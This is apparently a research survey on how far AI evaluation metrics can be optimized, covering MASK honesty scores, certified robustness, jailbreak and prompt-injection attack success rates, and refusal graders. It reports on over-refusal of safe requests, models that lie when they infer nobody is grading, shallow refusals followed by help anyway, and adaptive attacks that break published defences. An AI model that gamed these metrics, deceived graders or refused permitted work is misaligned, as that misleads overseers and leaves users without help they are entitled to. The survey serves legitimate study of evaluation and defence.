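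*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a similar approach. The best ideas from humans and from AI agents for improving honesty under pressure both involved training the model towards its own honest answers. The human proposal used no MASK data and was designed to keep neutral answers "committal", which guards against the third route in the table.

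Developers can also raise the score without retraining. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2% by altering the model's internal activations as it wrote. The gains were largest for well-known or supplied facts and smaller for statistics. Scores also vary widely between models without steering. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 45% for its own model and several comparable models, but 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

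It isn't clear how well a high score predicts behavior in other situations. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception. Models that scored as more honest tended to win less often, but the relationship was not statistically significant, and 12 models are too few to settle the question.

A more serious problem is that a model could score well on MASK because it infers that someone is grading honesty, and lie when it infers that nobody is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of an OpenAI model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewarded. Some believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. These beliefs made little difference to how often the model lied at an early stage of reinforcement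 learning, but a large difference at a late stage.

### Verdicts

The penalty for wrong answers is the only one of these metrics whose incentive a developer can prove correct. It is also the narrowest, because it rewards a model for knowing when it will match an answer key. MASK comes closest to measuring honesty, but it is the easiest to corrupt by training, because the model supplies both answers that the score compares.

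| Metric | Can developers optimize it? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | No | The options don't reveal which one is true, and they often do |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | Only together with a score for informativeness, and with new questions held back | The judge can recognize a false answer |
| Accuracy with a stated penalty | Yes, on questions with a reliable answer key | The model can learn to estimate its chance of being right and apply the threshold to it |
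| Long-form factuality | Lightly, with separate checks on relevance and coverage | Claims that a search can support are also the ones the reader needs |
| MASK | Not as published. Better with beliefs recorded before training and no credit for evasion | Neutral answers reveal what the model believes, and the model doesn't behave differently when it expects grading |

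## Certified robustness bounds as training targets

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Developers can test for this weakness by attacking the network, but a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten 8. A standard attack with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to change the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found a slightly altered image that the network classified as a 2.

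A certificate is a proof that a network's label stays the same for every input in a stated set. This set, called the threat model, contains every input the attacker may use. A common choice is all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which such a proof has been found. It can understate the network's robustness on those images, since a proof may exist that nobody found, but it can't overstate it, which makes it seem like a good training target.

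### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues' method pushes ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

1. Give each pixel a range, from its value minus ε to its value plus ε.
2. At each layer, work out the lowest and highest value that every unit could take. For a weighted sum, the centre of the new range is the weighted sum of the old centres. Its half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.
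3. Where the network replaces negative values with zero, do the same to both ends of the range.
4. At the output, compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class still wins, the image has a certificate.
5. In training, compute the loss from these worst-case scores and adjust the weights to reduce it.

For example, a tiny network takes two inputs, 0.6 and 0.4. It computes their difference and their sum, replaces the difference with zero if it is negative, and subtracts that value from the sum. The result is the correct class's score minus the score of the only other class.

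| ε | Range of the difference | Range of the sum | Proven minimum lead | True minimum lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The proven lead is too low because the method combines the smallest sum with the largest difference, even though no single input produces both. At ε = 0.25, the network is robust, but the method can't prove it.

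Training shrinks this gap. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to train a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, and tested it at an ε of 0.3. The interval method gave a worst-case error rate of 8.21%, while a much slower solver gave 8.05%. Optimizing the metric made the network easier to verify and the metric a more accurate measure of robustness, which is the reverse of what Goodhart's law predicts.

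Training with interval bounds lowered ordinary accuracy. On small versions of ImageNet photographs, a network trained this way got 16% right, compared with 51% for a normally trained network. It had certificates for only 6% of the photographs, even though the certificates only had to cover changes of at most one brightness level out of 255 per pixel.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a classifier without looking inside it.

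1. Make many copies of the image and add normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel.
2. Classify all the copies and answer with the most common class.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound p_A on the probability of the top class and an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up.
4. Certify the answer for every image within a distance R of the original, where

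R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each.

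The proof asks how much damage an attacker could do by moving the image, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. With two classes, the most vulnerable classifier consistent with p_A has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even for that classifier, a move of length d leaves the top class with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, that limit is again 1.16.

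The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks far too large for interval bounds. But the counts come from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of error, which researchers usually set at 0.1%. They also commonly run the network 100,000 times per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

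More noise doesn't always help, because it makes images harder to classify, even though the formula appears to give a larger radius for a larger σ. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Their best classifier for a radius of 3 had accuracies of 12% and 44%. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the average certified radius rose with σ up to a value between 0.5 and 1, then fell.

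### What happens when developers optimize the bound

Interval bounds are loose, and tighter methods keep track of how a network's units depend on one another. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five bounding methods and found that tighter bounds mostly produced less robust networks. They measured tightness by how much each method could certify on a normally trained network.

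| Bounding method | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy after training, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse. The hBox method is strictly tighter than intervals but still did worse, so the problem must be in the training. They traced it to losses that jump suddenly or change sharply when the weights change slightly, which makes the gradient unreliable. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses this by smoothing the loss.

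The best bound for measuring a network may be a bad one for training it. The leading methods no longer train with a valid bound. SABR, for example, propagates only a small box inside the permitted region, so its training score does not prove that the network is robust across the whole region. MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss on an attacked image. After training, a slow verifier searches for a proof of robustness for each test image. This arrangement is sound because a proof holds however the developers trained the network, whereas an honesty score computed by a reward model has no such guarantee.

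In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned these methods and improved on many published results. The table gives the configurations they list with the highest certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
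|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Intervals | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Intervals | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

Progress at the larger CIFAR-10 radius has nearly stopped. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32.0% in 2018.

Even these numbers are somewhat inflated, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate CIFAR-10 images instead, the test results were almost always worse. Every proof was still valid, but the share of images with a proof was partly luck, because picking the best of many noisy scores favors lucky ones.

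A badly chosen summary of certified radii can favor a useless classifier over a good one. Many papers on randomized smoothing report the average certified radius, which counts a wrongly classified image as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can make this average arbitrarily large, given enough noisy copies of each image. Suppose half the images are cats, half are dogs, and the noise level σ is 1. A classifier that always answers "cat" gets the largest radius that 100,000 copies can prove, about 3.8, on every cat and zero on every dog, so its average is 1.9. A classifier that recognizes both animals in 90% of noisy copies averages at most 1.28.

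Improving on easy images also raises the average. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues exploited this by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on the easy ones, and set a record on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results for σ = 1.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 1 | At radius 2 |
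|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.534 | 51.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS, the best earlier method | 0.815 | 43.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real, but the average hides the losses at small radii. They recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius. A developer who needs one number to optimize could fix the radius in advance, but a network can still score well overall with low certified accuracy on some classes.

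### A proof of stability is not a proof of correctness

A certificate shows that the network gives the same answer to every nearby input. In tests, researchers know each image's true label, so they can count only the certificates for correct answers, but nobody has those labels once the system is in use. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an attacker may have altered an image before the network receives it, in which case the network can issue a valid certificate for the wrong answer. They also warn that publishing certificates helps attackers by showing them where not to search.

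The choice of threat model raises a larger problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but the pixel distance is usually very large.

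The opposite mismatch occurs when a permitted change alters what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ε of 0.4, which lets every pixel change by up to 40% of the range from black to white. Within that limit, an algorithm altered 100 digits to make them look like different digits, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images.

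| | 100 images altered by algorithm | 50 images altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of people agreed on a new digit | 37% | 88% |
| Network agreed with people | 63% | 12% |

On the 100 automated images, the network still gave the original label 96% of the time. That is an excellent score on the certified metric, which assumes that the correct label never changes. Judged against human labels, however, the network was often wrong on these images and did no better than guessing on the handmade ones. If the permitted region contains an image of a different digit, a certificate for that region proves that the network makes a mistake somewhere inside it.

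Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance, and their evidence suggests that robust training causes it. Of the automatically generated images that changed people's answers at an ε of 0.3, an ordinary network labelled 33% as people did. A network trained against attacks of that size matched people on none of them, and agreement fell as the researchers trained against larger changes. Networks with this flaw can still score well in testing because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. The number of bright pixels, for instance, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large changes in brightness, but it is of little use for recognizing handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

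This is overoptimization, even though every proof behind the metric is correct. Enlarging the certified region improves robustness until the region includes images with a different true label. Enlarging it further forces errors. The two radii in Kaulen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are probably too small for this to matter much. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32/255, four times the larger radius, can alter what a CIFAR-10 image shows. Better certification methods would make the problem more pressing.

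### Certificates for language models

An attacker can rewrite a prompt completely without changing what it asks for, so a language-model certificate must specify which edits it covers. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from a prompt, runs a safety filter on the original and the shortened versions, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the harmful prompt itself, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter would have flagged that prompt alone.

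The number of checks the guarantee requires grows quickly as it covers more attacks. Covering a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, while covering up to three tokens inserted anywhere in a 30-token prompt takes 4,526. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of safe texts, and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. A filter that rejected everything would have a perfect certificate, so a developer can't optimize the certified score without also measuring how the system treats safe prompts.

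SmoothLLM adapts smoothing to text by changing random characters in several copies of a prompt and following the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its certificate. If each altered copy resists the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies resist is

Σ (N choose t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

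With ten copies, that chance is 99.4% if α is 0.8, but only 37% if α is 0.4. To calculate α, the certificate assumes that the attacker's suffix always fails once k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because real attacks weaken gradually. It instead uses a probability of failure fitted to known attacks. This is more realistic but gives up the main advantage of a certificate, because an attacker can look for a suffix that survives more changes than the known attacks do.

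*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that divides the prompt into a fixed part and a part the attacker may edit, deletes random pieces of the editable part, and combines the model's responses to many such samples. A simplified version shows the limits of this kind of proof. Suppose each sample keeps 20 of 100 tokens and the attacker changes three. About 51% of samples then contain none of the changed tokens, so the attacker can influence at most 49% of the responses. A majority of responses is certain to stay safe if more than 99% were safe before the attack. With four changed tokens, the attacker can influence 60% of the responses, and no certificate is possible.

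| Certificate | Inputs it covers | Inputs it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | A harmful prompt that the filter recognizes, plus a limited number of added tokens | Rewordings, and harmful prompts that the filter misses |
| SmoothLLM, original | A prompt plus a suffix that always fails once k characters change | Suffixes that survive those changes |
| SmoothLLM, probabilistic | Attacks that fail at least as often as assumed once k characters change | Attacks that survive more often |
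| Cheng and colleagues | A prompt with a limited number of changes to its editable part | Longer rewrites, and changes to the fixed part |

Cheng and colleagues also report that their method cut the success rate of one family of attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while keeping 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts. The result is good, but it was measured by running attacks, and the proof does not cover every attack in that family. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) applies smoothing to closed models as well, since the method needs only their responses. None of the certificates in the table would cover a user who asks for the same thing in different words.

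### The case for a narrow guarantee

Defenders of certificates can fairly point to the poor record of defences tested only empirically. Gilmer and colleagues, who criticise narrow threat models, count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. Later attacks cannot break a valid certificate in this way, because it covers attacks that no one has invented yet. The bounds also tend to be conservative. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the measured figure excludes inputs that the classifier already got wrong, and because the attacks were fixed in advance.

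Researchers can also widen the threat model. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes forms of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes, for example by allowing larger changes in some directions than in others. This could reduce excessive invariance if changes in those directions don't change the true label. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance measure that always ranks images with the same label as closer than images with a different one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Developers therefore can't expect to perfect the threat model before they have solved the classification task.

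The reply is strongest where something other than the certificate enforces the threat model. If ordinary software lets a user fill in only three tokens of an otherwise fixed prompt, a proof that covers any change to those tokens covers everything the user can do. Optimizing the certified score is reasonable in that case, as long as the developers also check that the protected answer is correct.

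## Attack success and refusal rates scored by an adapting adversary

Few language models have a useful certificate, so developers usually measure robustness by attacking the model. Testers take a set of harmful requests, try to make the model comply, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which a judge decides the attack succeeded. This method tends to overstate robustness because testers may miss attacks that work.

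A failed attack is sometimes almost no evidence that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its developers ran an automated attacker meant to improve by trial and error, but the attacker never got any signal about which attempts were better. So they did not count the failed runs as evidence, and claimed robustness only against attacks chosen in advance.

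### The maximum over attacks

Robust training looks for the system whose worst case is least bad:

minimize over systems θ: the average over requests x of [ maximum over attacks a in A of loss(θ, a(x)) ].

Here A is the threat model, and the loss is high when the attack works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives this formula for image classifiers. For each training image, the developer finds the permitted change that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

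If a developer could compute the maximum exactly, and the loss measured harm correctly, a loss of zero would constitute robustness within the threat model. Most tests replace A with a fixed list of attacks, S. Since S is only part of A,

maximum over S ≤ maximum over A,

and the list can only make the system look better than it is. The fixed list also turns a constitutive metric into an indicator, because a chatbot can memorize the listed attacks and still fail against others.

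An adaptive adversary searches the set of attacks A again for each new system. It may still miss the most successful attack, but a system can't defeat it just by recognizing old attacks.

### Defences that passed their own tests

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading 2018 conference. The designers claimed, without proof, that these defences withstood attackers with full access to the network. Attack programs usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change the image so that the network's error grows fastest. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless without removing the errors that attackers could exploit. Once the researchers worked around this, six of the seven failed completely and one failed partly. Training on the worst attack found for each image, as in the formula, held up much better, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes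 of about 8 brightness levels per pixel.

The study also listed five warning signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients, and cautioned that they might not catch every case. Other researchers then began to use the list as a target, treating the absence of those signs as proof of real robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the checklist can't support that conclusion.

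An evaluation described as adaptive can still be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They took 13 recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one. A common fault was that the original researchers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

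Language model researchers then repeated the older mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most originally had reported attack success rates near zero, usually measured against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated searches. Stronger adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and raised the rate for one from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters tested still let through 71% of attacks.

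None of these studies drew a random sample of defences, so the counts don't estimate how many defences fail in general. But they are strong evidence about the tests, because each time the published score failed to predict what a determined attacker could do.

Results from 2026 follow the same pattern, with smaller gaps in some cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one small model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a standard fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent against that attack.

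In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But this result comes from one attacker, and a filter of this kind can miss an encoded secret.

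### Training against an attacker that adapts

A developer who wants to train on an attack score has to keep updating the attacker. Training removes the weaknesses that the current attacker can find, so its success rate soon falls whether or not other weaknesses remain. Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if it accounts for the latest version of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that training against an attack that often misses weaknesses leaves a model unable to resist stronger attacks.

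Some developers already retrain the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in a browser agent before criminals do. According to company statements quoted by ITPro, OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, focusing on attacks that currently work. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

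The score also needs a stated attack budget, because repeated attempts alone can raise it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Attempts per request | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 392 | 98% | 32% |

The last row comes from a real comparison, discussed in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A paper reported 89% success for its own method, which had 392 attempts per request, and 31% for a rival, which had one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues then asked an older Llama model the same unaltered questions 50 times, with very random sampling, and got a success rate of 83%. A model could therefore seem to improve between two tests only because the second allowed fewer attempts.

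The budget should specify what the adversary knows about the defence as well as how many attempts it gets. Nasr and colleagues got past one defence 76% of the time without using any details of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

Finally, the developer needs an attacker that was not used in training. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a model's test data. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against treating automated attacks as a target, but they also say that the only adversarial training known to give meaningful robustness searches for new attacks inside the training loop. A developer can follow both points by training against one attacker and scoring the model with another. The final attacker should have different blind spots, so a group of people would work better than a fresh copy of the training attacker. If the developer keeps revising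 the model until it passes, the final attacker becomes part of training too, and the developer needs a new one.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both attacker and defender at the same time. When the defender gives a harmful reply, the attacker's reward equals the defender's penalty. Across 14 benchmarks, this cut attack success by up to 95% in models that already had safety training. The attacks were also 17.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which fell into a few repeated patterns.

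They also prove that at equilibrium, the defender's replies to every possible request get an average score of zero or above from the reward model. This assumes the reward model gives a harmful reply a negative score, a bare refusal zero, and a safe, useful reply a positive score. If some request drew a negative average score, the attacker would send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything, so this couldn't be an equilibrium.

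Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee covers only safety as the reward model scores it. The guarantee also allows a useless defender that refuses everything. If the attacker always sends requests for which no reply scores better than a refusal, neither side can gain by changing, so this is also an equilibrium. In training, the attacker therefore also disguises harmless requests as dangerous ones and earns a reward if the defender refuses them.

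### The objection from the attacker's skill

A retrained attacker with a large budget may still be weak, in which case a low success rate reflects the attacker's limits. In a case study on faithfulness, *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models as attackers against the same two targets. The table shows four of the attackers.

| Attacker | Success against Llama-3.1-8B | Success against Llama-3.1-70B |
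|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.3% | 13.0% |

The larger target's failure rate varied almost eightfold depending on the attacker. The choice of attacker also changed which target ranked as safer. Six of the eight attackers did better against the smaller target, but the strongest, Phi-3.5-mini, did better against the larger one. Phi-3.5-mini is among the smallest of the eight, so a developer can't pick the best attacker by size.

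Human attackers still succeed where automated search fails. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks could not be automated is now too strong. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones, and proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

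An adaptive score can't certify a system, but it can still be useful for training. An attack that works exposes a real fault, whoever found it, and fixing that fault helps if the fix covers more than that one attack. The remaining success rate is only a lower bound on the risk, so treating it as an estimate is a mistake. It applies to a specific attacker and date, and developers need to measure it again as attackers improve. Comparing defences also requires testing them against the same attackers. For defences that work outside the model, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the field still has no standard, independent procedure for doing this.

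### Cheap ways to refuse

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model can score perfectly by declining every request, and it can score well by learning little more than the opening words of a refusal.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained version began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The original version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced each reply to start with a short apology and refusal. The rate fell even though the model itself was unchanged, because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

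Safety training seems to take this shortcut. When Qi and colleagues compared models with and without safety training on harmful answers, most of the difference was in the first few tokens. If a reply didn't open with a refusal, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. This happens because reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. Once a model consistently opens with a refusal, it rarely produces replies that open any other way, so training has little chance to correct what would follow.

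Developers can train models to keep refusing beyond the opening words. Qi and colleagues trained on examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which often improved robustness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and found that the model suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. An ordinary refusal rate would barely change in either case, because the models already began their responses with a refusal.

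A refusal may not last through a conversation either. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) followed AI agents after they first refused an unsafe request. Claude Opus 4.6 went on to carry out the unsafe task in 8% of those cases, and Mistral Large 3 did so in 60%. A test that stops at the first refusal would count all of these cases as safe.

### Graders that count anything except a refusal

Many attack studies count an attack as successful if the model doesn't refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) shows that this counts useless answers as successes. One paper claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

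Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests with checkable answers. An AI grader decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

StrongREJECT gives a reply that agrees to help but contains nothing useful a score of zero, the same as a refusal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared graders with the median judgment of five people on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of the 17 attack methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), while StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85. This is partly because attacks that get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse.

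This error makes models look more dangerous than they are, while missed attacks make them look safer, but a developer can't assume the two errors cancel out. In training, a grader that counts every non-refusal as harmful pushes the model to refuse even when it could answer harmlessly. StrongREJECT removes that incentive but, like AgentHarm, scores a less capable model as safer.

Graders can disagree enough to reverse a comparison between models. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight graders the same replies from two Llama models, and the reported success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable than Llama-3, by 4.4% to 1.9%, while another rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%. Labels from one human annotator showed almost no difference. The second grader flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the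 annotator considered harmless. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, so training against that grader would penalize a model for declining politely.

A grader's overall accuracy doesn't settle whether its comparisons are fair. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

(share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly counted) × (1 − α).

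Suppose two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader judges about 80% of replies from each correctly. If it catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, the measured rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second system, the measured rate is 60%. A developer could lower the measured rate by 14 points just by moving the model towards a style of reply that this grader misjudges in the model's favour.

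### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

The obvious way to catch a model that refuses everything is to test harmless requests too. *XSTest* (2023) used 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and found that models often refuse safe requests that sound unsafe, apparently because they react to particular words. *OR-Bench* (2024) generates such requests automatically, and defines over-refusal as declining when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

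A simple way to combine the two rates appears in *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging models:

balanced score = (harmful requests refused + 100 − harmless requests refused)/2,

with both rates in percent. Some invented policies show what it rewards.

| Policy | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 50 |
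| Refuses half of all requests at random | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Refuses requests containing certain words | 90% | 20% | 85 |
| Opens with a refusal when the request is harmful, then helps anyway | 100% | 0% | 100 |

Pairing removes the advantage of refusing everything, but it doesn't make the metric constitutive. As the last row shows, a system can still get a perfect score while giving out everything it should withhold. That row assumes a grader that looks only at how a reply begins, and such graders are still in use. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) detects over-refusal by comparing only the opening of a reply with standard refusal phrases. A better grader would catch that trick, but the score would still depend on sorting a finite set of requests, which a system can do by surface features.

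Closely matched requests make surface features less useful for telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at a company with an interest in scientific uses of AI, contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks that differ in whether the target protein is harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. *RefusalBench* judges models by Youden's J, which in its usual form is the refusal rate on dangerous requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The balanced score is 50 + 50 × J. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate, so selecting the model that refuses most would have missed it.

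A program could still get a perfect J without understanding any request. The benchmark sorts its proteins using public lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, so a program with the same lists could refuse every listed target. Refusing also may not always be right here, because the benchmark is about legitimate research and has a separate set of 15 prompts that models should refuse. Nine of 18 leading models often gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest tasks, which a yes-or-no measure of refusal can't represent.

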